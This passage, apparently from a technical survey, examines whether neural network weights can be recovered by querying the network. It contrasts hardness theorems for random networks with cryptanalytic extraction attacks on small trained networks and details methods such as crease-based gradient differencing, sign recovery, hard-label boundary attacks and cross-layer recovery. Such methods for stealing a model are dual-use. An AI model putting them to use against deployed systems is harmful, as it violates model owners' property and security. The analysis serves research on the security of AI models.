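*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) reverses the order in which the 2020 theorem chooses the weights and the input distribution. The adversary first fixes any distribution over inputs with d coordinates, as long as every input has length √d. Photographs rescaled to that length would qualify. The weights are then drawn at random from a normal distribution, with variance 1/m in a layer that receives m numbers. This is Xavier initialization, a standard starting point for training.

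Let f be such a network of depth i. Depth here includes the final linear step, so depth 3 means two hidden layers. Let L be the activation's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a unit can magnify a change in its input. The activation is scaled so that its average squared output on a standard normal input is 1. The theorem states that for every large enough q there is a polynomial p of degree q^(i−1), which depends on the weights, such that

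average of |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ 14(L + 1)³ / q^(1/2^(i−1)).

The average is over both the weights and the inputs, and the hidden layers must be wider than a certain constant. If the depth is fixed, the bound shrinks toward zero as q grows. An algorithm can learn polynomials of fixed degree in polynomial time because they have only polynomially many coefficients to fit. Random networks of constant depth are therefore learnable from random examples to any constant error, with no unproven assumption. Training another ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, also achieves this.

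The proof replaces every activation in the network with a polynomial of degree q to form a shadow network. With i − 1 hidden layers, the shadow network's output is a polynomial of degree q^(i−1). This approximation is accurate on average if the input was fixed before the weights were drawn. The weighted sum that reaches a first-layer unit then follows a standard normal distribution, and in wide networks the same is nearly true of later layers. A polynomial can follow a ReLU closely only over a limited range and diverges outside it, but here it only needs to be accurate for likely values of the weighted sum. For L = 1, a polynomial of degree 99 is enough for an average squared error of at most 1/100.

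The first step of this argument would fail if the adversary chose the inputs after seeing the weights. In the example with weights (0.4, −1.3), the tailored inputs always give the weighted sums that the secret weights (1, −1) would have given, and those sums need not follow a bell curve.

For an attacker, however, the polynomial running time is useless. The difficulty is in how the error bound grows from layer to layer. For L = 1, an error of 0.0008 after one hidden layer can become about √(12 × 0.0008) ≈ 0.1 after the next, so the early layers need extreme accuracy. Take depth 3, L = 1 and a target error of 0.1, where typical outputs have a size of about 1. The bound requires

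14 · 2³ / q^(1/4) ≤ 0.1,

so q must be at least 1,120⁴, or about 1.6 × 10¹². The polynomial then has degree q² = 1,120⁸, which is about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is roughly twice the number of boxes in the hidden-box network, and here it is only the exponent. The paper's bound on the running time is the size of the network raised to a constant times this power.

For numbers of this size, the formula overstates the work because the degree is much larger than the number of inputs. Counting the polynomial's possible coefficients directly gives about 10^21,800 for 1,000 inputs, which is also impractical. For the ReLU, the required scaling makes L equal to √2, and the exponent rises to about 2.3 × 10²⁶. Some smooth activations have a much better bound, with an exponent of about 50 times an unspecified constant, but this is still impractical for a network with 1,000 units.

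These are upper bounds, so faster learners may exist. Under the theorem's conditions, typical random networks of constant depth are not hard to learn to within a fixed error, so no hardness result can hold for them at that accuracy. Their random weights therefore don't work like the key of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient learner can learn to within a small constant error.

Daniely and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can learn random networks to error ε in time that is also polynomial in 1/ε. In their setting, this is unresolved even for two hidden ReLU units. The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs, and there is evidence that those are hard to learn.

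### Deep random networks and statistical queries

That evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which don't have access to individual examples. Such an algorithm specifies a function ψ of an input and its label and a tolerance τ, and receives the average of ψ(x, f(x)) over the input distribution, with an error of at most τ. Despite the name, it doesn't have query access in the sense used in model extraction, because it can't choose inputs. Random examples are enough to answer a statistical query. Averaging ψ over roughly 1/τ² of them gives the required accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples.

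Gradient descent fits this description, as Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) show in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*. Suppose a network N with parameters θ tries to predict labels y. The average gradient of the squared error ½(y − N(x))² is

average of N(x)·∇N(x) − average of y·∇N(x),

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to θ. The first average doesn't involve the labels at all. The second is a statistical query about the correlation between the labels and a function that the learner already knows. If the target has almost no correlation with any function that the learner might try, the gradient gives no useful direction.

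Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, prove that deep random networks have this property. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and each unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum. If two inputs are at an angle θ, a random unit gives them different signs with probability θ/π. Let c be the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. After one random layer, the expected cosine is

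(2/π) · arcsin(c).

Two very similar inputs, with c = 0.9, have an expected cosine of about 0.71 after one layer. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 for layers two through five, and about 0.015 after ten layers. From then on each layer multiplies the cosine by about 0.64, so a deep network's outputs for the two inputs are practically unrelated.

Take any fixed function g that a learner might use in a query. For nearly every random draw of the weights, the average of g(x)·f(x) over inputs x is close to zero, because the contributions of different inputs are almost uncorrelated. The typical square of this average shrinks exponentially with the depth h. So unless the tolerance is exponentially small, "zero" is a correct answer for almost every draw, and the learner finds out almost nothing about the weights from it. Das and colleagues conclude that a learner whose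 tolerance is not that small needs a number of queries exponential in h to do noticeably better than guessing. If h grows faster than log n, that number grows faster than any polynomial in n.

The theorem does not depend on any unproven assumption. Its bound is nearly tight, because multiplying all the weight matrices together gives a linear function whose correlation with the network is about 0.8^h.

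Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, extend the result to other activations, including the ReLU. They also show that every such algorithm fails with constant probability, whereas Das and colleagues had shown only that it fails for some draws of the weights. But their result assumes that activations are normalized to have mean 0 and variance 1 on standard normal inputs, and that each layer's output is rescaled to length 1. This matters because, as Das and colleagues note, without renormalization most outputs of a deep random network concentrate around zero, and the function becomes trivial to learn.

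They also tried to learn such networks in practice. A random "teacher" network with 512 inputs and 50 units per layer labeled 10 million random inputs. They then trained a "student" network on these examples, using the teacher's architecture but not its weights. The score was the probability that the student ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Students scored close to 1 when the teacher was shallow, but the score fell to 0.5 as the teacher's depth rose toward 20. For teachers with sigmoid units (smooth versions of the sign), the score was still 0.95 at depth 11 and then dropped abruptly. Doubling the student's width made no significant difference.

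Das and colleagues asked whether deep random networks are hard in the cryptographic sense but did not settle the question. Their one piece of evidence is that any small group of outputs looks almost like independent coin flips. These groups contain at most about n^(1/4) outputs, or ten for a network with 10,000 inputs, while an attacker may send millions of queries. The result also has to exclude opposite inputs, because a sign network without biases always gives x and −x opposite labels. An attacker who queries a few such pairs can therefore distinguish the network from a random function. This doesn't let the attacker copy the network, but it means the network is not a pseudorandom function as it stands.

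Statistical-query bounds are also limited because they cover only methods based on noisy averages. On the parity networks of Chen and colleagues, solving linear equations can succeed where every such method fails. Even ordinary stochastic gradient descent falls partly outside the statistical-query model, because it processes training examples one at a time.

### Results for each order of choice

The table lists the results by who chooses the weights and inputs, with the theorem on pseudorandom functions for comparison. "Averages" means statistical queries.

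| Source | Weights | Inputs | Access | Depth | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Set by hand from a random key | Gaussian | Queries | Constant | DDH or LWE | Hard |
| Daniely and Vardi | Random | Adversary picks the distribution after seeing the weights | Random examples | 2 | Random K-SAT is hard to refute | Hard |
| Daniely and colleagues | Adversary picks them, then small noise | Gaussian | Random examples | 3 | Local pseudorandom generators | Hard |
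| Daniely and colleagues | Adversary picks them, then small noise | Random bits plus noise | Random examples | 2 | Local pseudorandom generators | Hard |
| Daniely and colleagues | Random | Adversary picks the distribution before the draw | Random examples | Any constant | None | Learnable to any constant error |
| Das and colleagues | Random, sign units | Random strings of ±1 | Averages | More than log n | None | Hard for some draws |
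| Agarwal and colleagues | Random, normalized units | Random strings of ±1 | Averages | More than log n | None | Hard with constant probability |

Only the first row covers an attacker who can make queries, and the weights there encode a key. None of the papers in the table proves that networks with ordinary random weights are hard to learn on average for an attacker who chooses the inputs.

An attacker who can make queries can overcome the hardness of two of the hard families. For the random depth-2 networks, the attacker can remove the cap by scaling down the inputs. The noisy depth-3 networks are built on a local generator, and the attacker can find its seed by choosing which positions to query. Noise doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can choose inputs well away from the thresholds where rounding is unreliable, and can still tell an output of zero from an output near 1. Deep random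 networks may be hard to learn even with queries, but no theorem in the table shows that they are.

### Trained weights

Training starts from random weights and changes them to fit the data, so trained weights are neither random nor chosen to defeat a learner. Because the data come first, the weights depend on the inputs. In Daniely and Vardi's 2020 theorem, the adversary instead fits the inputs to the weights.

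The proof of the positive theorem also doesn't apply under either kind of dependence, because it needs weights that are independent of the inputs so that the weighted sums follow a bell curve. A unit trained to respond to edges or to the word "not" may receive sums with a quite different distribution. So neither the positive theorem nor the hardness theorems show whether an attacker can learn a trained network.

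Deep random networks are hard to learn because they separate similar inputs, which conflicts with the purpose of training. A random sign network of depth 10 gives two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 practically unrelated labels, and a classifier that did this to two photographs of the same cat would be worthless. Training can also separate inputs. When Agarwal and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average similarity between test images inside the network fell as accuracy rose. But a good classifier still has to give images of the same class the same label, and a learner can exploit this regularity.

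The theorems for deep random networks also assume that every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Agarwal and colleagues expected their analysis to extend easily to convolutional networks, but they left transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as an open problem. To rely on premise 2, a model owner would need a hardness result that covers trained weights and an attacker who can make queries, and the work on random and noisy weights doesn't provide one. The available evidence about trained weights comes from attacks on trained networks.

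## Recovering the weights of trained networks

Cryptographers have recovered the weights of small trained networks using only queries. Their attacks exploit the creases where a ReLU network's linear pieces meet. In a trained network these creases are easy to find, and each one reveals the weights of a hidden unit. The networks in the hardness proofs also have creases, but an attacker either almost never finds them or learns nothing secret from them.

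### How a crease reveals a unit's weights

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x, y) = 3 · max(0, 2x − y + 1).

An attacker who sees only outputs starts by looking for the crease along some line, say y = 0. The output is 15 at x = 2 and 15.6 at x = 2.1, so the slope there is 6. At x = −2 and x = −1.9 the output is 0, so the slope there is 0. The slopes differ, so there must be a crease in between. If there is only one, it lies where the two straight pieces, 6x + 3 and 0, meet, at x = −0.5. A fifth query at that point returns 0, as predicted.

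The attacker then measures the slopes in both input directions on each side of the crease. The gradient changes from (0, 0) on the left to (6, −3) on the right. The difference is the unit's weight vector (2, −1) multiplied by its outgoing weight 3. The attacker can't separate the two factors but doesn't need to, because rescaling a unit in this way leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The weighted sum must be zero at the crease, so 6 · (−0.5) − 3 · 0 + b = 0, which gives b = 3. The copy max(0, 6x − 3y + 3) equals f everywhere.

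In a larger network, the gradient at any point combines the contributions of all active units. But usually only one unit switches at a given crease, so the others contribute the same amount on both sides and cancel when the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare this to differential attacks on ciphers, which extract information about a key from the outputs for pairs of slightly different inputs.

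The jump doesn't show on which side the unit is active. For every number z,

3 · max(0, z) = 3 · max(0, −z) + 3z.

A unit and its mirror image therefore have the same crease and the same jump, and differ only by a linear function that other units could supply. In the example, the zero gradient on the left shows which of the two is present, but in a larger network the other units obscure it. The sign that distinguishes them is only one bit per unit, but for most networks the 2020 attack took exponential time to find it.

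### Trained and constructed networks

Training tends to put creases where an attacker can find them. If a unit is inactive on every training example, gradient descent gets no signal for changing its incoming weights. If it is active on every example, it behaves like a linear function on the data. A unit that has learned something nonlinear is therefore active on some examples and inactive on others, and its crease crosses the line segment between any active example and any inactive one. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) studied two trained image classifiers with 64 hidden units each, and found that 60 units in one and 57 in the other switched between active and inactive somewhere in the region they searched.

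The hidden-box network, by contrast, outputs zero on all but a 2⁻⁸⁰ fraction of inputs. Its 30 tent units do switch outside the box, but the final unit is inactive there, so the switches don't affect the output. A search that compares the slopes at both ends of the line finds that both are zero and stops.

In the pseudorandom network with rounded inputs, by contrast, the creases are easy to find, but the jumps at the edges of the plateaus come from the alarm, which contains no secret. The inputs to the units whose weights depend on the key change only when some coordinate is on the ramp between 0 and 1, and there the alarm holds the output at zero, so the attacker never sees any of these units switch.

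### What the attacks assume

In slides for a talk on the 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues ask whether queries can reveal a network's parameters and answer "Yes" with an asterisk. The footnote limits this answer to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers and precise inputs and outputs. It also excludes "pathologically worst-case" networks, such as one that encodes a satisfiability problem. The table shows how the attacks and the hardness results differ in their main assumptions.

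| Assumption | Why the attack needs it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses any real-valued input and sees precise logits | Slopes come from tiny differences between outputs | Hardness results for random examples or noisy averages |
| The weights are in general position, with no exact coincidences such as two units with parallel weights | Each crease must belong to a single unit | The subset-sum network and the threshold gates, whose units share the same weights |
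| Every unit switches on inputs the attacker can reach, and the output shows it | Without a visible crease there is nothing to measure | The hidden box and the pseudorandom network |
| Width and depth are limited | Computing time and rounding errors grow with both | Deep random networks |

The pseudorandom network resists extraction because an attacker never sees its secret units switch on or off. Its depth does not explain the resistance, since it can have as few as six hidden layers and attacks on trained networks have reached eight.

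An attacker who can choose inputs also avoids an older hardness result. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether some three-unit network fits a given set of examples. The problem is hard for worst-case sets of examples, but an attacker with queries can request examples that make it easy.

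Access to logits helps but is not essential. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that creases remain visible if the interface returns probabilities for all classes. Adding noise or returning only labels would stop the 2020 attack, though later work has developed attacks that need only labels.

### Query algorithms with guarantees

The attacks on trained networks are heuristics, which can fail on an unlucky target. For shallow networks, there are algorithms with proofs.

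Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) prove in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries* that an algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer by querying it, to within an average squared error of ε on Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the input dimension, the number of hidden units, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε.

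The theorem doesn't assume general position, so the algorithm must handle units that nearly cancel. Three units can form a narrow bump on a line, with zero slope on both sides, and a binary search will miss it. The algorithm instead cuts a random line into short equal intervals and measures the gradient in the middle of each. A bump that fits between two measurements is narrow, and because the weights are bounded it is also low, so missing it adds little to the average error. Chen, Klivans and Meka show that at most two units or a linear function can replace a cluster of many similar units. The algorithm derives candidate units from the differences between the measured gradients, then uses linear regression to find a combination that approximates the target.

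The copy may have quite different weights from the target. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover networks exactly under mild assumptions of general position. Their algorithms work for networks with one hidden layer, and for most networks with two hidden layers in which the first has fewer units than there are inputs and fewer than the second has. The hidden box doesn't meet this condition because it has 30 units in its first hidden layer and one in its second.

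These methods break the random depth-2 networks that Daniely and Vardi proved hard to learn from random examples. Scaling down the inputs removes the cap and leaves a network with one hidden layer. The algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka would learn this network, but only for Gaussian inputs, and the hardness theorem uses inputs tailored to the weights. So the attacker needs exact recovery, which is simple in this case.

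Along a random line, each unit switches once. Its outgoing weight is 1, so the gradient changes at that point by the unit's weight vector or its negative. Suppose two units have weights (1, 2) and (−3, 1), and the attacker moves in the direction of increasing x. The first unit switches on, which changes the gradient by (1, 2). The second switches off, which changes it by (3, −1). Before either switch, only the second unit is active, so the gradient is (−3, 1), the negative of the second change. The attacker can conclude that the second unit was active at the start and has weights (−3, 1), and that the first was inactive and has weights (1, 2).

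With more units, the attacker has to find which jumps add up to minus the starting gradient. This is a subset-sum problem with vectors instead of numbers. It is easy because there are far fewer units than input dimensions, so random weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent and the attacker can find the subset by solving linear equations that have only one solution. The recovered network is correct on every input distribution, including the adversary's. These networks are therefore hard to learn only if the learner cannot make queries.

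Neither theorem covers deep random networks. Chen, Klivans and Meka's applies only to one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's stops at two.

### From one hidden layer to eight

In a deep network, a random line crosses creases from every layer. Carlini and colleagues start by treating each crease as if it belonged to the first layer. The crease of a first-layer unit is flat, so measurements at two points on it give the same weights up to scale. A deeper unit's crease bends wherever it meets the crease of an earlier unit, and measurements at two points on it usually disagree. The attacker therefore keeps the weight vectors that turn up repeatedly. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and treat them as the inputs to a network with one layer fewer.

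Their largest target was a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and a single output, for a total of about 100,000 parameters. The attack took about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 2⁻²⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁸) on any input in the region considered. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on the same architecture had a worst-case error of about 34.

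Checking that two networks agree everywhere is NP-hard in general, as the subset-sum construction shows. But Carlini and colleagues could bound the error because they had the target's weights. They matched each recovered unit with the original and calculated how much the remaining differences could change the output. A real attacker could not make this check without the target's weights.

The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters. Rounding error was one obstacle. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to prevent them from recovering the third, so they had to refine each layer before moving on.

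The other obstacle was recovering each unit's sign. If the layers are narrow enough, the attacker can find one input that raises a unit's weighted sum above zero and another that lowers it below zero, without changing the rest of the layer. Exactly one of these changes leaves the output the same, which shows which side is inactive. If a layer is wider than its input, the attacker generally can't control its units separately. For such layers, the attack by Carlini and colleagues tries every combination of signs, which means 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for 256 units. They note that almost all interesting networks in practice have a layer that is wider than its input.

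Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a method they call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a point on a unit's crease, they change the input slightly in a direction that affects this unit much more than its neighbors. The change passes through the unit to the output if the unit becomes active, but not if it becomes inactive. A single test can mislead because the other units also respond, so they tested 200 points per unit.

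They tested it on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But this experiment started from weights already known up to sign, so it did not recover the network from queries alone. When Liu and colleagues ran the wiggle on the same network with up to a million crease points, it got 15 signs wrong. One wrong sign typically ruins the recovery of the next layer. Liu and colleagues got every sign right by using the wiggle only for the clearest cases and solving linear equations for the rest, but this too assumed that the earlier weights were known.

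Liu and colleagues found that recovering the weights up to sign was harder than previous work had assumed. Earlier attacks had not got past the third hidden layer, except on one network with an unusually narrow fourth layer. One reason is that the attacker often has too few independent measurements. For example, if three units in layer 2 are active at some point but only two in layer 1, the three layer-2 outputs can move in only two independent directions, however the attacker changes the input. The equations for a layer-3 unit's weights then have three unknowns and infinitely many solutions. In the fourth layer of one trained network, only about 6% of the crease points gave a unique solution. Liu and colleagues combined the possible solutions from pairs of points on the same crease, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

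Creases from deeper layers cause a second problem. Two points on a deep unit's crease can give matching measurements if the same units are active in the layers between. The attack then wrongly assigns the deep unit to the current layer. To catch these cases, Liu and colleagues follow the crease and check whether it bends somewhere that the layers recovered so far don't explain.

With these repairs, they extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units from queries alone, on a desktop processor. The MNIST network took under two hours and about 300 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 20 hours and 930 million. Deeper networks require many more queries per parameter. The attack needed roughly 44,000 for each of the MNIST network's approximately 6,800 parameters, compared with 30 per parameter for the network with one hidden layer.

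The copies were good but incomplete. For the CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output. This figure overstates their success because 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. So they also measured coverage, the share of inputs on which no missing weight matters, and found about 73% for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the MNIST one. A single missing weight in the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network affected 23% of inputs. Where the copy was complete, its outputs were within 0.04% of the target's.

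On a network with 16 units per layer, the full attack stopped at the seventh hidden layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 units, with low precision. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, however, they recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each deeper layer. The information was still reachable through queries, but accumulated errors stopped the full attack.

### Unknown architectures and other activations

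All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the network's layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) shows that the attacker can work these out during the attack. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starting from 1, and checks how the guess affects the rest of the attack. If the true width is 8 and the guess is 10, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly two zeros, because the two extra units don't exist. If the guess is 8 or lower, these zeros don't appear. Other signals identify the last hidden layer and its width. Shen and colleagues used this method to extract a range of fully connected ReLU networks, so keeping the architecture secret does not reliably protect such a network.

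The activation function seemed to be a firmer limit on extraction. Carlini and colleagues called the ReLU the only fundamental assumption of their attack. Canales-Martínez and colleagues wrote that their method could not extend to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which lack the ReLU's abrupt change in slope.

Researchers first extended the attacks beyond the ReLU to other activation functions with sharp bends. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, studied a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a trained slope instead of setting them to zero. Since such a unit never blocks a signal completely, earlier ways of finding its sign fail or become unreliable. But the change between neighboring linear pieces also reveals the slope, and their attack recovers the slope and sign together. It works even if the interface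 returns only the probabilities of the top few classes. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, added attacks on several more functions, including the step function.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, CRYPTO 2026) extended extraction to smooth functions, including the sigmoid and two functions common in language models, GELU and SiLU. The attack requires the function to become nearly linear outside a narrow region. SiLU, for example, is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 9.9995 at z = 10 and −0.0005 at z = −10. If a SiLU replaces the ReLU in the example at the start, the gradient still changes from almost exactly (0, 0) to almost exactly (6, −3), but gradually. An attacker can compare the nearly linear zones on either side and use higher derivatives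 in between.

Asselineau and colleagues report that weights are easier to recover with several of these functions than with the ReLU, and that an attacker can also identify an unknown activation function. They conclude that neither using a smooth activation function nor keeping the function secret is an effective defense. This removes what had seemed the clearest structural reason the attacks could not apply to modern networks.

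### The distance to deployed models

These networks are still tiny. The largest one that Carlini and colleagues extracted has about 100,000 parameters and one hidden layer, and the larger of the two eight-layer networks has about 25,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Even at 30 queries per parameter, extracting a network of that size would take about 5 trillion queries, and the deeper networks needed far more queries per parameter.

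Liu and colleagues found that the attack is less likely to confuse units from different layers when a layer is wider. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 units per layer, only three of the 189 candidates came from deeper layers. But width makes the computation that combines measurements very slow. Chen, Dong and colleagues also found that this way of recovering weights, including the 2020 version, fails if layers widen too much.

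The experiments also give the attacker unusually broad access. The target computes with 64-bit numbers, and the attacker may send any real values. Liu and colleagues searched a box with coordinates up to 1,000 in each direction, far beyond normal pixel values. An interface that accepts only ordinary 8-bit images would rule out both such extreme inputs and the tiny steps needed to measure slopes. Large models usually compute with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which keep only two or three significant digits and would hide many of the differences that the attacks measure.

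These attacks also don't cover every architecture. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method applies to convolutional networks, which are a special case of fully connected ones, but they exclude skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer. Transformers have skip connections. They also use attention, which multiplies quantities computed from different parts of the input and so isn't piecewise linear. In addition, a language model's users send words, so they can't make the tiny changes to the input that these attacks need.

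Partial recovery doesn't automatically give a useful classifier either. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined recovered weight directions with training on the target's labels. Although their implementation had access to the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters, the copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of predictions. On small synthetic networks, agreement was about 99% or higher, but the researchers stress that such agreement doesn't show that the weights are correct.

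Premise 2, that the deployed model is like the networks no efficient algorithm can learn, is therefore false for small trained networks. Nobody has shown this for large networks by extracting their weights. But the obstacles there are the resources required, rounding, restricted inputs and a lack of methods for transformers, and none of these is a proof of hardness. In 2020, attacks required a known architecture and ReLU units, and reached at most three hidden layers. By 2026, separate attacks had overcome each of these limits.

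## Where trained networks resist exact recovery

An attacker who sees precise outputs can recover the weights of small trained networks, but this doesn't show that natural weights are always easy to recover. The best evidence that they aren't comes from deep networks that output only labels. Attacks on weights depend on seeing each unit switch between active and inactive, and in deep trained networks some units almost never switch.

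### Extraction from labels alone

With hard-label access, the attacker can't measure slopes, and crossing most creases doesn't change the label. The attacker can still locate the decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to another. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues argued in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Eurocrypt 2025) that the shape of this boundary is enough to recover the weights. The boundary is flat within each linear piece of the network and bends where it meets a crease.

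Suppose a network labels a point (x, y) "dog" if y is greater than max(0, x) and "car" if it is smaller. Its boundary runs along the horizontal axis to (0, 0) and then climbs diagonally. The attacker finds the boundary points (−2, 0) and (−1.9, 0) by repeatedly halving the distance between a point labeled "dog" and one labeled "car". The attacker then follows the line through these two points until the boundary leaves it. At x = 1, for example, the boundary is at y = 1 instead of 0. The boundary bends at (0, 0), so some unit switches there.

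This bend is one point on the unit's crease, and the attacker needs a second point to find its direction. If the boundary with a third class bends at (0, 5) because of the same unit, the crease is the line x = 0, and the unit's weights are a multiple of (1, 0). The attacker must therefore find at least two bends for every unit and work out which bends come from the same unit.

The only earlier hard-label attack of this kind took exponential time, and its largest targets had four hidden units. Carlini and colleagues argued that their attack needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time. They reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. They said the attack could fail if a unit has no effect on the shape of the decision boundary or if a system of equations has no unique solution, but they considered both unlikely in a normally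 trained network.

However, this experiment was a proof of concept, not an attack from outside. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that it used the network's gradients and other internal information. It also left out the time needed to group the bends by unit, which Carlini and colleagues expected to take weeks. After timing the original grouping method on a small sample, Chen and colleagues estimated that it would need about 94 years to group 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network of the same size. Their own method recovered that layer in about six hours, although they too used gradients to find the bends.

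### Units that almost never switch

The polynomial bound also assumes that an attacker can find bends for every unit with polynomially many queries. That is reasonable if each unit is active on roughly half of all inputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this assumption fails in deep networks.

A unit is persistent if it is inactive on at most a small fraction ε of inputs from a stated distribution, and dead if it is active on at most that fraction. An attacker who can send N queries is unlikely to see either kind of unit switch if ε is below 1/N. In earlier work, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no persistent units in their network, and Carlini and colleagues called them rare.

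Ito and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each network had 20 layers, with 256 units per hidden layer, and average test accuracy was 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. They then fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and recorded how often each unit was active. For each layer, they noted the share of inputs on which the least often active unit was active, and the share on which the most often active unit was inactive. Both shares fell exponentially with depth. The shares also fell exponentially in an untrained network with random weights, tested on a billion inputs, so training is not the only cause.

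A unit that rarely switches also produces few bends. If a unit is active with probability p, it is in different states on two random inputs with probability 2p(1 − p). When Ito and colleagues collected a million bends from a network, each unit's share was roughly proportional to this probability. The probability is 0.5 for a unit that is active half the time and about 0.000002 for a unit that is inactive on one input in a million. An attacker would therefore find about 250,000 bends from the first unit for every one from the second.

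### What one missing unit does to later layers

An attacker can leave out a dead unit with little effect, because the copy's output changes only on the rare inputs that activate the unit. Leaving out a persistent unit matters more, since it sends a varying number to the next layer on almost every input.

Suppose a layer has two units, one with output a, which the attacker has recovered, and a persistent one with output u, which the attacker has missed. A unit in the next layer switches where

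2a + 3u + b = 0.

To recover this unit, the attacker looks for a linear equation that the previous layer's outputs satisfy at all of the unit's bends. Without *u*, no such equation exists, because *a* takes different values at different bends. The attacker can only choose the best-fitting equation, and its weights will be wrong.

Ito and colleagues derived a bound on the angle between the true weights and the estimated ones. The bound is zero only if certain quantities line up exactly, which they don't expect in a trained network. In an experiment, they left a single persistent unit out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then it leveled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, though an attacker can't choose the target's width. Measured as one minus the cosine of the angle, this error fell roughly in proportion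 to 1/d on MNIST and 1/d^1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, where d is the width.

Because the attack works layer by layer, one missed unit can corrupt every later layer and stop the attack. The attacker could keep sending queries until the unit switches, but the number needed grows exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues therefore conclude that the 2025 attack does not always run in polynomial time. They expect persistent units to cause the same problem for attackers who see logits.

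### Recovering persistent units through the next layer

The same paper also contains a way around the problem, which Ito and colleagues call cross-layer extraction. As long as a unit is active, its ReLU changes nothing, so the unit computes a linear function of the layer before it. Suppose the missed unit computes u = z₁ − 2z₂ + 5, where z₁ and z₂ are outputs of the layer before. Then the unit in the next layer switches where

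2a + 3z₁ − 6z₂ + (15 + b) = 0.

The attacker has already recovered everything needed to compute a, z₁ and z₂, so each bend gives an equation in which only the coefficients are unknown. Enough bends determine the coefficients (2, 3, −6) up to scale. The last two coefficients are the persistent unit's weights multiplied by 3. The unit with output a must be active at some bends and inactive at others, since otherwise its contribution could not be separated from those of z₁ and z₂.

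The attacker never learns the constants 5 and b separately, but needs only their combined effect, 15 + b, to build the copy. The copy includes the persistent unit without a ReLU. If a layer has several persistent units, each unit in the next layer reveals a different mixture of their weights. If there are as many independent mixtures as persistent units, the attacker can reproduce the persistent units' effect but can't tell them apart.

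Ito and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks with 64, 128 and 256 units per layer, whose fourth layers contained 1, 2 and 13 persistent units respectively. The method found the correct number each time, and the weights it recovered spanned almost exactly the same space as the true weights, with a largest angle of about 10⁻⁸ between the two spaces. Ito and colleagues stress that their attack and the original are both theoretical, because both assume the attacker can measure bends without noise.

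### A unit that switches on one input in a trillion

Suppose a persistent unit is inactive on a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, or about one in 1.1 trillion. An attacker sending 1,000 random queries per second would take about 35 years, on average, to hit one such input, so waiting for the unit to switch is an impractical way to recover it exactly. But a copy that treats the unit as always active differs from the target on at most that fraction of inputs.

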